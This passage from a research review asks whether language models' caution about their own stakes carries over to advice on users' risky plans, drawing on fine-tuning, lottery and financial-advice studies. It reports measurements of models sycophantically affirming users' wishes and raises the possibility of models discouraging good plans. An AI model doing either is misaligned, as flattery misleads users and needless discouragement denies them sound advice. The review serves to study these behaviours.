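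The findings also complicate Dhoot and colleagues' argument that a trained character extends to unfamiliar questions. In the steering experiment, descriptions of a risk-taking character did not affect choices. However, steering changes a model's activations only temporarily, while training changes the model itself and can connect processes that were separate. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. Training could therefore spread a disposition even if steering does not reveal one beforehand.

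Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, describe human decisions as combining fairly persistent preferences with adjustment to context. A similar description would fit the models' stable rankings and shifting thresholds, but the internal evidence doesn't settle whether a model has a general preference that context could adjust.

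### What alignment training changes

Ouyang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether alignment training makes models cautious. They focused on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model from 2023, because it started with relatively little alignment training. They trained three versions on questions and answers that demonstrated harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, with about 60 examples for each principle, and a fourth on all 178 examples. They then compared the four versions with the original model on the same risk tests.

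| Version | Stated willingness to take risks, 0–10 | Staked on the gamble, out of $10 | Allocation to stocks, 0–10 | Allocation to stocks when told to love risk, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 5.84 | 7.23 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 5.40 | 7.12 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 6.92 | 8.70 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 6.26 | 7.30 |
| Combined | 4.05 | $1.05 | 3.49 | 3.92 |

The combined version was more cautious on every measure, but training on a single principle had mixed effects. All three single-principle versions staked less on the gamble than the original did, but the helpful and honest versions put more into stocks. The helpful version also called itself risk-averse in all 100 trials while reporting a greater willingness to take risks. These results do not support the claim that each kind of alignment training makes a model more risk-averse.

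Results conflict on how the original model describes its own attitude to risk. In the table that compares the versions, 54 of its answers are risk-loving and none are risk-neutral. In the survey of 50 models, 54% of the same model's answers are risk-neutral and only 4% are risk-loving. The paper's first version, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), also describes the original as mostly risk-neutral. Training may therefore have changed the model's self-description less than the later table suggests.

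The wording of the gamble is also ambiguous. The model has a 67% chance of losing its stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet." If the model gets its stake back as well when it wins, each dollar it bets earns about 16 cents on average, and a risk-neutral player should bet everything. If the two and a half times includes the stake, each dollar loses about 18 cents on average, and a risk-neutral player should bet nothing. Training could have changed how a model reads the offer. The stock and bond test avoids this ambiguity, and in that test only the combined version was much more cautious than the original.

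Ouyang and colleagues also told each version to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it chose. Like the original, the single-principle versions put more into stocks when told to be risk-loving. The combined version's allocation barely changed, at 3.92 points under the risk-loving instruction, 3.43 under the risk-neutral one and 3.61 under the risk-averse one. The researchers interpret this as a persistent aversion to risk that instructions cannot easily override.

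The combined version's other choices suggest that it may simply have become less responsive. In the test with six gambles, it always picked the second-safest option, even when it was told to be risk-averse and could have taken a certain $28. An especially cautious chooser should have taken the $28. Its answers to the willingness question did follow the instructions, rising to 6.22 when it was told to love risk, so it described itself as bolder without investing much more. This resembles the gap between self-report and behavior in the steering experiment.

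The training may also have damaged some of the model's abilities. Its score on a general intelligence test fell slightly, from 29% to 25%, but its accuracy at identifying sentiment dropped from 70% to 17% and its score on riddles from 33% to 10%. Training another copy of the model on 178 unrelated examples would help show how much of the change in risk-taking came from the ethical content and how much from retraining a small model on a narrow set of answers.

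The experiment included four other models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Across all five, a 10% increase in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2–8% reduction in its willingness to take risks. The calculation uses more than 2,000 responses per test but compares only five models, and Mistral had the largest increase in its ethics score. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on all three principles, and further training had little effect on its ethics score or its attitude to risk. This is consistent with earlier alignment having already made it cautious, but the researchers could not test GPT-4o before that alignment.

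Ouyang and colleagues' broader survey found that models with better safety ratings tended to be more risk-averse. The relationship was weak, with the safety ranking accounting for only about 9% of the variation in two of the risk rankings. Developers who invest heavily in safety may also use different data or build larger models, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of alignment training.

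A forecasting exercise shows how training might affect advice without changing a model's attitude to risk. The researchers gave the Mistral versions transcripts of earnings calls and asked how each company would change its capital spending. On a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase), the original model's average forecast was 0.124. The single-principle versions averaged between 0.009 and 0.050, and the combined version averaged 0.001.

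The forecasts of the harmless, helpful and honest versions were lower than the original model's but more closely related to what the companies later spent. Their training may have improved how they read the evidence, so the lower forecasts aren't necessarily a sign of caution. The combined version's forecasts were not significantly related to later spending, and its average near zero is hard to interpret because "no information is provided" also counts as zero. An assistant trained in this way might discourage a startup investment without any carry-over, because it sees less promise in the company or can no longer extract much from the pitch.

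Tests of newer models have not settled whether alignment makes models cautious. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve of the models they tested in June 2026, as one would expect if it does. But they did not test versions of those models from before alignment, and the models could have learned caution from human writing during pre-training. The researchers did show that training can set a model's attitude to risk directly. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow either a nearly risk-neutral utility function or a more risk-averse one, its portfolio choices closely matched the target. Ordinary alignment training could therefore plausibly shift risk attitudes by accident, but this experiment does not show the direction or size of any such shift in current assistants.

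### Which score could predict advice

The steering results make questionnaires a poor way to predict a model's advice, although they cover more than financial risks. DOSPERT, for example, includes recreational risks, and *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models and added a scale for ethical decisions. But a model's stated reluctance to skydive could change without any change in the risks it accepts, and there is no reason to assume that its advice to someone who wants to take up skydiving would match its questionnaire answers.

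However, advice is given in words, so in that respect it is more like a questionnaire answer than a move in a card game. A model might describe itself as cautious, advise cautiously and still play boldly. Kocielnik and colleagues did not measure advice, so their results cannot rule this out. This possibility is a reason to include a questionnaire as a rival predictor in a study of verdicts, even though it predicts the models' own behavior badly.

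Repeated choices with known odds are a better starting point. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test can place models on a common scale and correct for the order of the options, and it does not depend on a model's estimates about an uncertain business. But it covers only one financial task. Sun and colleagues' approach is closer to real advice because the model must assess an uncertain situation before acting, but differences in how models rate danger can distort the scores.

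The most credible predictor would combine the two. A researcher could measure choices in several tasks with stated odds and use the score only for models that rank roughly the same in all of them. An overall score would be misleading for a model like Grok 4, whose caution depends on the task. Some of the choices should also involve careers and dangerous hobbies, since agreement between two financial tests would be weak evidence of how a model judges skydiving.

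Such a score should be measured on the exact version of the model that gives the advice. Ouyang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 staked an average of $5.65 on the $10 gamble, while version 0.2 staked only $2.73. An assistant's risk score may become outdated when its developer updates the model, even if users still see the same name.

Until researchers compare such scores with actual verdicts, the scores can support at most a prediction that, among models that rank consistently across tasks, the more cautious ones should recommend fewer risky plans when the odds, the stakes and the user's risk tolerance are the same, but not how many fewer. The user with $100,000 cannot yet use them to work out how much of an assistant's reluctance to correct for.

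## Whether caution about the model's own stakes extends to the user's

No published study appears to have compared models' scores on risk tests with their verdicts on users' risky plans, though one may exist in this fast-growing literature. The closest studies each cover only part of the comparison. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take a proposed action, describing the odds sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. The models answered yes, no or uncertain, which is very close to a verdict. They also rated the action's risk and their own confidence, but neither rating measures a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang and colleagues measured that attitude but compared it with the models' own investments instead of their advice.

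### Choosing for a person

Lotteries that a model plays on someone else's behalf test this more directly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens had no value outside the game. Each model chose for itself, for a human and for another AI system, and when choosing for others it had to estimate what they would prefer. The researchers varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent. On their scale, about 9.5 tokens is risk-neutral and a lower number means more caution.

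| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.44, but with only nine models, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.23). Without Claude Opus 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, it falls to about −0.26, although the other seven models' scores for themselves vary too little to predict much.

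Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are the most informative cases because both are close to risk-neutral with their own tokens but clearly cautious with a person's. Kimi gives up about a fifth of the gamble's average value to spare a human the risk. That caution can't be carried over from its choices for itself, since it shows none there. A researcher who tested only those choices would expect neutral advice and might get much more cautious advice.

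Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that such models represent humans as more risk-averse than AI systems. That would be a reasonable guess about an average person but too cautious for a user who is comfortable with risk. The instruction to estimate the human's preferences may also have encouraged the guess. A user who asks about a friend's startup doesn't usually give that instruction, so the model might use its own attitude or some other default instead.

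Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret. It is slightly cautious for itself, more cautious for a human and roughly neutral for another AI system. Its caution for itself could explain some of its caution for the human, but if it applied its own attitude to everyone, it should also have been cautious for the AI system.

Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reliably distinguish between the three recipients. Mikaelson and colleagues think that many newer models simply choose the option with the higher average payoff. A model can carry this neutral attitude toward risk over to a user's decision, just as it can a cautious one. If it did so with the startup, it would recommend investing whenever the chance of success was above a third. The user with logarithmic utility needs 46%, so at a 40% chance of success the model would recommend a venture that is too risky for her.

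The token game probably understates how cautious some models would be with her $40,000. When the researchers told the models that each token was worth $10 to the human, Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent fell another 0.67 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5, which had been neutral, became slightly cautious. In a separate test with dollar gambles for the models themselves, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff when that payoff was $10 and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8%.

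These are still choices between lotteries, so a model that picks the guaranteed tokens on a person's behalf hasn't had to evaluate a business plan, explain its choice or advise an eager user against going ahead.

### Training a model to be cautious with its own money

A stronger test is to change how cautious a model is with its own resources and see whether its choices for users change too. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built the tools for this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, though they wanted to know whether a model that learns caution with small sums stays cautious when the stakes are astronomically high. They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles, and the most effective methods raised its rate of choosing the safe option at astronomical stakes from 2% to about 70%. Their test also includes questions about risking computing time,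 human lives or a user's money.

Dhoot and colleagues used the same questions to test the character training described earlier. They trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models to value a change of *x* dollars in their own wealth as

*u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

This is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich it is. With this function, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, so the attitude looks moderate at small stakes. If the startup cost $40 and offered an $80 gain, the agent would accept it at a chance of success above about 47%. With $40,000 at stake and an $80,000 gain, the same agent would reject the startup unless its chance of failure was below about 1 in 10^173. An assistant that applied this attitude to users' plans would advise against almost anything that could lose them a substantial sum.

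One question about the model's own money begins by telling it, "You have your own bank account," with a balance of $70,000. The model must choose between these gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The second gamble has an average payoff of $678,800, compared with $14,280 for the first. But the first is correct under the target utility function, which at these stakes depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything. The user-money questions offer similar choices between gambles with a user's money.

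Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the cautious character and trained each model on each version. The table shows how often the models chose the option that fits the target, before training and after training on whichever version worked best for choices about the model's own money.

| Model | Own money | Computing time | User's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% → 53.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 45.3% → 54.7% |
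| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% → 85.6% | 18.7% → 75.2% | 23.3% → 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% → 39.3% | 28.8% → 43.3% | 32.4% → 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% → 90.5% | 23.3% → 81.3% | 21.3% → 26.0% |

Only Gemma-4-12B clearly became more likely to make the target choice with a user's money. The reported percentages imply about 150 scored answers per model in the user-money set, so a difference of 10 points or less could be chance. Qwen3.8-27B made the target choice with users' money 29.0% of the time on average across all twelve versions, slightly less often than before training. Gemma-4-31B learned the attitude more thoroughly than Gemma-4-12B and extended it to computing time, but hardly applied it to users.

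Some of Gemma-4-12B's change had nothing to do with risk. As a control, the researchers trained the models on an unrelated character, an enthusiastic keeper of a small-town mineral collection. That training alone raised Gemma-4-12B's score on users' money from 23.3% to 36.7%, about two-fifths of the rise in the table.

Another control gave Gemma-4-31B a risk-seeking character. Its rate of target choices fell to 3% with its own money but nearly doubled with users' money, from 21.3% to 41.3%, which was higher than any of the twelve cautious versions scored on users' money. Excessive caution and recklessness both lower the score on the user-money questions, so this result alone does not prove that the risk-seeking model became careful with users' money. But its risk-seeking clearly did not extend to users in any simple way.

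### Two confounds in the training

The character description included an instruction to keep the attitudes separate. One statement begins, "My caution applies to my own resources, not everyone else's," and adds that the model follows a user's risk preferences instead of imposing its own. Gemma-4-31B may have learned to do this. The risk-seeking character had a matching statement, which might have led the model to expect users to want more care than it took with its own money. These results are therefore evidence that a model can learn to separate its own stakes from a user's, but not that it would do so without being told to.

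The training questions, however, may have taught the model to give cautious advice directly. Dhoot and colleagues used 960 open-ended situations, including 160 requests for advice, ten each on subjects such as personal finance, careers, startup strategy and life planning. The first question in the set is whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. The model wrote answers, and a copy of it that could see the character description calculated how likely it would have been to write the same words. Training then made the model's answers more like those the copy would have given. If the cautious character affected the copy's advice, the model was being trained to give cautious advice, and any change in how it treats users' money could come from that training instead of from its attitude to its own resources.

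The published figures do not separate these effects, but neither applies to a comparison group. Dhoot and colleagues also used Zhang and colleagues' methods to train the models on about 1,000 worked answers to low-stakes gambles over the model's own money. This training included no requests for advice and no statement about respecting users' preferences. In the most effective variant, some questions had two or more equally good options.

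That variant raised the rate of target choices with users' money from 23.3% to 78.0% in Gemma-4-12B, from 21.3% to 80.7% in Gemma-4-31B and from 45.3% to 74.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. It had no such effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which also did not become more cautious with its own money. This is the best available evidence that a model's caution about its own stakes can extend to a user's.

However, the models may have learned how to answer a certain kind of question instead of acquiring an attitude toward risk. The training and test questions both present menus of gambles with stated odds, and most of the gambles with users' money could resemble the training questions regardless of who owns the money. In Gemma-4-31B, the trained caution extended more strongly to users' dollars (80.7%) than to the model's own computing time (54.4%), the reverse of what character training produced. Whether the stakes were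 dollars or computing time seems to have mattered more than who owned them.

When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu of options, those trained on worked answers often copied the format of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble. Someone asking about her friend's startup doesn't supply a menu either, so the caution these models showed with users' money might disappear in an ordinary conversation.

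### Whether the two attitudes have to match

In their Forethought paper, Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI can be averse to risk with its own resources and still take the risks its user wants. They compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking more risk with the fund's money. Designers could structure an AI's pay to have the same effect.

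To apply such a payment to the startup example, suppose the AI can win a fixed $100 bonus, and its chance of winning is one percentage point for every $10,000 the user ends up with. It then has a 10% chance if she keeps her savings, 18% if she invests and the startup succeeds, and 6% if it fails. Investing gives the AI a better chance of the bonus whenever the startup's chance of success is above a third, which is the risk-neutral threshold. The AI's risk aversion makes no difference because the bonus is always $100. If its chance of winning rose with the logarithm of her wealth instead, the threshold would be 46%, which suits the user with logarithmic utility.

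Chat assistants don't receive bonuses, so their training has to separate caution about their own stakes from their advice about users' stakes. The hedge fund comparison suggests that this is possible but takes deliberate effort, which a developer who made an assistant cautious by accident may not have made.

Thornley and MacAskill also discuss how the separation could fail. Training a model to avoid risk might give it a broader character that is timid, unambitious or easily satisfied. The model could then discourage users from founding companies, even though its training never involved their money. They recommend experiments to find out which characters emerge. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, a side effect that supports the general worry. They did not test whether the models also became less encouraging to users.

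### Patience and risk aversion in financial advice

Researchers can measure risk more easily in financial advice than in advice about careers or dangerous sports, because an assistant can recommend a specific amount to save or percentage to put in stocks. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write the questions they would ask an assistant about their finances. They sent versions of these questions to GPT-5.2 and used a second model to turn its written advice into numbers. They then simulated the lives of people who followed the advice every year, with realistic wages, job losses and investment returns.

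The simulated savers built up larger reserves than most of the respondents had. Nearly all of them owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and they reduced the share they held in stocks as they aged past 45. But in retirement they withdrew less of their savings than economic theory recommends. They also cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they could afford not to. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

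Advice to save more and withdraw less sounds cautious, but Choukhmane and colleagues describe it as unusually patient. Their life-cycle model gives each future year's spending a weight, set by a discount factor β. A person chooses spending *c* in each year *t* to make this sum as large as possible on average:

β⁰*u*(*c*₀) + β¹*u*(*c*₁) + β²*u*(*c*₂) + …

A β of 1 means next year's well-being counts as much as this year's, and a lower β means it counts less.

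Suppose a retiree has $100,000 to cover two years, with no interest and no uncertainty. If she values both years equally (β = 1), she should spend $50,000 each year, however risk-averse she is. An adviser with logarithmic utility who tells her to spend $45,000 now and keep $55,000 is acting as if β were 55/45, or about 1.22. We can infer from this advice how much weight the adviser puts on the future, but not the adviser's attitude to gambles, because the plan involves no risk.

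How much to put in stocks is a better guide to risk aversion. In the simplest textbook model of investing, the best share is

share in stocks = *m* / (*γs*²)

where *m* is the average return on stocks above a safe investment, *s* is the standard deviation of stock returns and γ is relative risk aversion. The discount factor doesn't appear. If stocks earn 4 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 18%, someone with γ = 2 should hold about 62% in stocks and someone with γ = 3 about 41%. An adviser can therefore be very patient and quite bold. The opposite combination is also possible, as Dhoot and colleagues' models suggest, since their training made the models more averse to risk and more eager for immediate rewards.

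Caution and patience are harder to separate in real life, where careful people also save because they fear what might happen. A retiree who may face a $20,000 medical bill next year has a good reason to keep money in reserve. Choukhmane and colleagues' model includes uncertain earnings, employment, investment returns and length of life, but if it omits a risk that the assistant accounted for, some of the assistant's caution will look like patience.

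GPT-5.2's willingness to recommend stocks to nearly everyone is evidence against a strong, general aversion to risk in its advice. It might still advise against investing in the friend's startup, because it also advises people against individual shares and cryptocurrency, and a standard argument for diversification would count against the user putting 40% of her savings into one company. A single attitude to risk could therefore lead an assistant to recommend the stock market and discourage the venture.

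### The default when the user says nothing

Other findings suggest that a model's default may be too bold for some users. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models investor questionnaires. GPT's answers described a moderately aggressive investor, Gemini's a moderate one and Llama's a somewhat conservative one. Choukhmane and colleagues cite work by Anastassia Fedyk and others in which models' preferred portfolios resembled those of younger people with high incomes. Such a portfolio would be too risky for a retiree on a small pension.

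But models do not give every user the same default. Choukhmane and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a man" to questions that had not revealed the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of stocks to men than to women who asked the same question. This accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice given to men and women, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Adding the user's race made almost no difference.

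If the assistant had only applied its own attitude to risk, the gender label would not have changed its response. The assistant probably inferred something about the user from the label, perhaps including her risk tolerance. That inference can be just as wrong as applying its own attitude, since a woman who is comfortable with risk may receive advice meant for someone more cautious.

### When users state their risk tolerance

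A user can tell the model how much risk she is willing to take so that it doesn't have to guess. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tests how much difference this makes, using details of 800 households that had answered a question about risk tolerance more than once. For households whose answer had changed, switching only that answer in the prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the least sensitive to the answer and Mistral Large 4 the most.

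The models may have relied too heavily on stated risk tolerance. A one-level difference in it moved their recommendations by 19.5 to 28.5 points, but households one level apart differed by only about 10.4 points in the stocks they actually held. Actual holdings are a rough standard, because people often leave their investments alone even when they should change them. Still, someone who answered differently on another day could receive very different advice even though their ability to bear a loss hadn't changed.

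A model can adjust its advice to a user's stated risk tolerance and still carry over some of its own. Suppose one assistant recommends 40% in stocks to a user with moderate tolerance and 65% to a user with high tolerance, while another recommends 60% and 85%. Both raise their recommendation by 25 points for the more tolerant user, but the second recommends 20 points more than the first in each case. If the stated tolerance fully displaced the models' defaults, their recommendations should converge once they knew it. *Investor risk profiles* found that assigning a tolerance changed each model's risk score considerably, but this does not show that the scores converged.

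A label such as "high risk tolerance" also leaves room for the assistant's default attitude to risk. It could describe the neutral adviser's 33% threshold for the startup or the logarithmic adviser's 46%, so two assistants could follow the label faithfully and still use different thresholds. The user would leave less room for that default by saying that she could accept an even chance of ending up with $60,000 or $180,000.

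### Human advisers

The Canadian financial advisers described earlier, whose own portfolios predicted their clients', are still the clearest example of what carry-over would look like. There appears to be no comparable result for language models.

Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and others that compared recommendations from ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. The models were far more sensitive to the client's risk preferences, although their recommendations also varied considerably from one attempt to the next. An assistant that responds strongly to a stated preference may be less likely to impose its own. But many people who ask about a career change or a startup will not state a preference, and an assistant might not ask for one as a professional adviser would.

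The advisers' portfolios are also weaker evidence about risk attitudes than they first appear. An adviser who holds a lot of stocks may be tolerant of risk, or may believe that stocks will do well and recommend them for that reason. Similarly, a model that is optimistic about startups might bet on them in a test and recommend them to users because of that optimism, whatever its attitude to risk.

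Research on people choosing for others is also inconclusive. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that people are often, though not always, more cautious on another person's behalf, but Thoma cites a meta-analysis that found no consistent pattern. In the token game, several models were more cautious when choosing for a human, and none was reliably bolder. They may have learned this from human writing about responsibility for others, or from training that rewards care toward users. Either way, their choices for a person are probably a better starting point for predicting their advice than their choices for themselves.

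## How far a user's wishes move the verdict

Few tests so far have involved a user who hoped for a particular answer. People who ask about a friend's startup often hope for one, and that hope can change an assistant's verdict no matter how cautious the assistant would otherwise be.

Questions like hers are common. Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Careers and finance together came to about 14,000 conversations, though many probably involved no great risk. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) cites research in which practical guidance, a broader category, was the most common use of ChatGPT.

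### Models and people as advisers

One way to judge whether assistants agree too readily is to compare them with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, did this with 11 models and concluded that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice
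- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong, all of them posts in which readers had blamed the writer
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, including irresponsible ones

Another language model judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or wanted to do. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum disputes and affirmed 47% of the potentially harmful actions. On the open-ended requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report a 47% higher rate for the models, which would mean about 57% if the increase is relative and 86% if it is in percentage points.

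These rates exclude answers that took no explicit position. For the median model, only about 29% of answers to open-ended requests (885 of 3,027) counted. An assistant that usually told people to weigh their options and occasionally told them to go ahead would therefore score very high, even though it didn't tell most users to go ahead.

The comparison also shows how often models affirm people, which is different from how far they shift toward what a person wants. A model that was optimistic about everyone's plans would affirm users more often than people do, but would give an eager user and a nervous one the same verdict.

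The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columns. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that almost all of this material is from Reddit, where the norm is to argue. Even an ordinary polite adviser might look sycophantic compared with such replies.

They therefore compared a model with people giving advice in live text chats. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. A language model, using prompts from Cheng and colleagues, judged that 87% of the ChatGPT advisers had affirmed the participant's choice, explicitly or implicitly, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

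The difference between models and people therefore does not depend on Reddit. But almost no adviser, human or model, challenged the participant outright, so the humans who did not affirm a choice mostly stayed neutral. The human advisers also wrote only about 65 words per conversation, while the model wrote 525. Writing less gave them fewer chances to affirm anything, which may explain part of the gap.

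Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how to divide the money. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, and did so again when the prompt cast it as an adviser. In live conversations, however, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers' £36. Its direct answers were therefore a poor predictor of its advice. This result concerns generosity rather than risk aversion, but a model's lottery choices could also fail to predict its verdicts once a user joins the conversation.

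The suggestions below £97 were not necessarily sycophantic. The prize would belong to the participant, so how much she wants to keep is relevant to how much she should give, just as her risk tolerance is relevant to whether she should invest.

### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in the guidance conversations and found it in 9% of them. The rate was generally low except in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Relationships account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, and the remaining domains together average about 7%. That average combines careers and finance with health, law, parenting and other subjects, so it gives only a rough idea of how often Claude was sycophantic about risky plans.

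The 9% rate and the figures from Cheng and colleagues measure different things, so the apparent conflict between them may not be real. For example, an assistant that endorses a sensible career change affirms the user without being sycophantic. Anthropic also studied only its own models and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. Its staff checked a small subset of the judgements by hand.

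The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. An assistant that fails to do these things agrees too much, so the classifier cannot detect too much discouragement. If an eager user described a startup with excellent prospects and Claude told her to keep her money in the bank, the classifier would probably count this as frankness. The 9% rate could therefore be accurate even if Claude also talked many people out of good plans.

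Claude gave sycophantic answers in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and an average of 15% elsewhere, which may help explain the high rate of sycophancy there. The figures do not prove that pushback caused the difference, since people may argue more about problems where Claude already tends to side with them.

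Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways people had pushed back, and used them to train newer models. A separate instance of Claude graded the new models' answers against the company's constitution. The researchers then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved in other domains. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data.

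A model that had learned to discourage everyone would also have done well on this test. The constitution used in training treats excessive caution as a fault, which should have made this less likely, but the reported sycophancy rates cannot show whether it did.

### Swapping the option the user favors

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measures the effect of a user's wish by changing the wish and keeping the decision the same. It uses 20 personal decisions, and a revised version from October 2026 covers 106 models. Ten of the decisions are matters of taste, such as what to name a cat. The other ten are more consequential, including whether to accept a job at a startup or a stable corporation, whether to save or invest a bonus, and whether to move to a new city.

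Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so one user favored the startup and another favored the corporation. Each model could answer only yes or no. Suppose that, when the user states no preference, a model says yes to the corporate job 70% of the time and to the startup 30% of the time. When the user has already settled on the option, those rates rise to 90% and 58%. The average rises from 50% to 74%, so the user's wish adds 24 points. Asking only about the corporate job would have shown an increase of 20 points, because its yes rate was already high and had less room to rise. Using both options also cancels out any constant habit of saying yes.

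When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, from 48% when the question was worded neutrally. It rose in 105 of the 106 models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect grew from 19 points to 42 after training on preference comparisons.

Asking for confirmation had a different effect. The table shows how often the models said yes when the user asked a neutral question, ended the question with a confident "right?" or ended it with a tentative "maybe?".

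| Question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one option is better, without naming the other | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Whether one option is better, with both named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Whether the user should go with an option | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, models agreed least often with users who sounded confident, more often with those who asked neutrally, and most often with those who sounded unsure. When users asked whether they should go with an option, ending the question with a confident "right?" lowered agreement in older and newer models alike. When they asked whether one option was better, without naming the other, that ending tended to lower agreement more in newer models than in older ones from the same company. For this second question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and raised it by 7 in Claude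 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option, although both users had revealed the same preference. Newer models therefore do not necessarily resist users' wishes in general. Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the question. If a developer trained a model against one familiar way of seeking agreement, the model could pass a test that used the same wording and still defer to users who expressed their wishes differently.

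The user with the startup might therefore get different verdicts depending on how she reveals that she wants to invest. Asking "I should put the money in, right?" might make a model less likely to endorse the plan than a neutral question would, while saying "I've decided to put the money in" might make it more likely to.

The effect of "right?" did not differ detectably between consequential decisions and matters of taste. The difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −7.2 to 3.9. This comparison covers only the first wording of the confident question, so it does not establish that a stated decision moves verdicts on jobs as much as verdicts on cats' names.

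The 24-point increase may overstate sycophancy. If someone has settled on the name Luna for her cat, that is a good reason to think it is the better name. Someone who has settled on a startup job may also know things about the offer that she has not mentioned. Part of the increase may also come from models' habit of saying yes to people who make statements. When Parikh replaced yes and no with arbitrary letters, much of older models' agreement with "right?" disappeared. Parikh reports this check only for "right?", not for stated decisions.

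A fall in agreement is also hard to interpret, because a model that agrees less often may be hedging more instead of advising against the option. A person who read some of the longer replies found that 24 of the 47 that began with "no" were refusals to choose or variants of "it depends".

### Quitting, moving and investing

The questions in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) are closer to the plans this report is about. Cahyono and Subramanian wrote 100, divided equally among ending a relationship, quitting a job, having children, relocating and making a large investment. In one, the user has inherited a large sum and is thinking of putting nearly all of it into a single opportunity.

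Five models answered on a five-point scale from no to yes, with "need more information" in the middle. The researchers then sent a second message and recorded whether the answer changed. In one version, the user wrote, "I want to do it. Agree with me." In another, the user said they did not want to do it and asked the model to agree.

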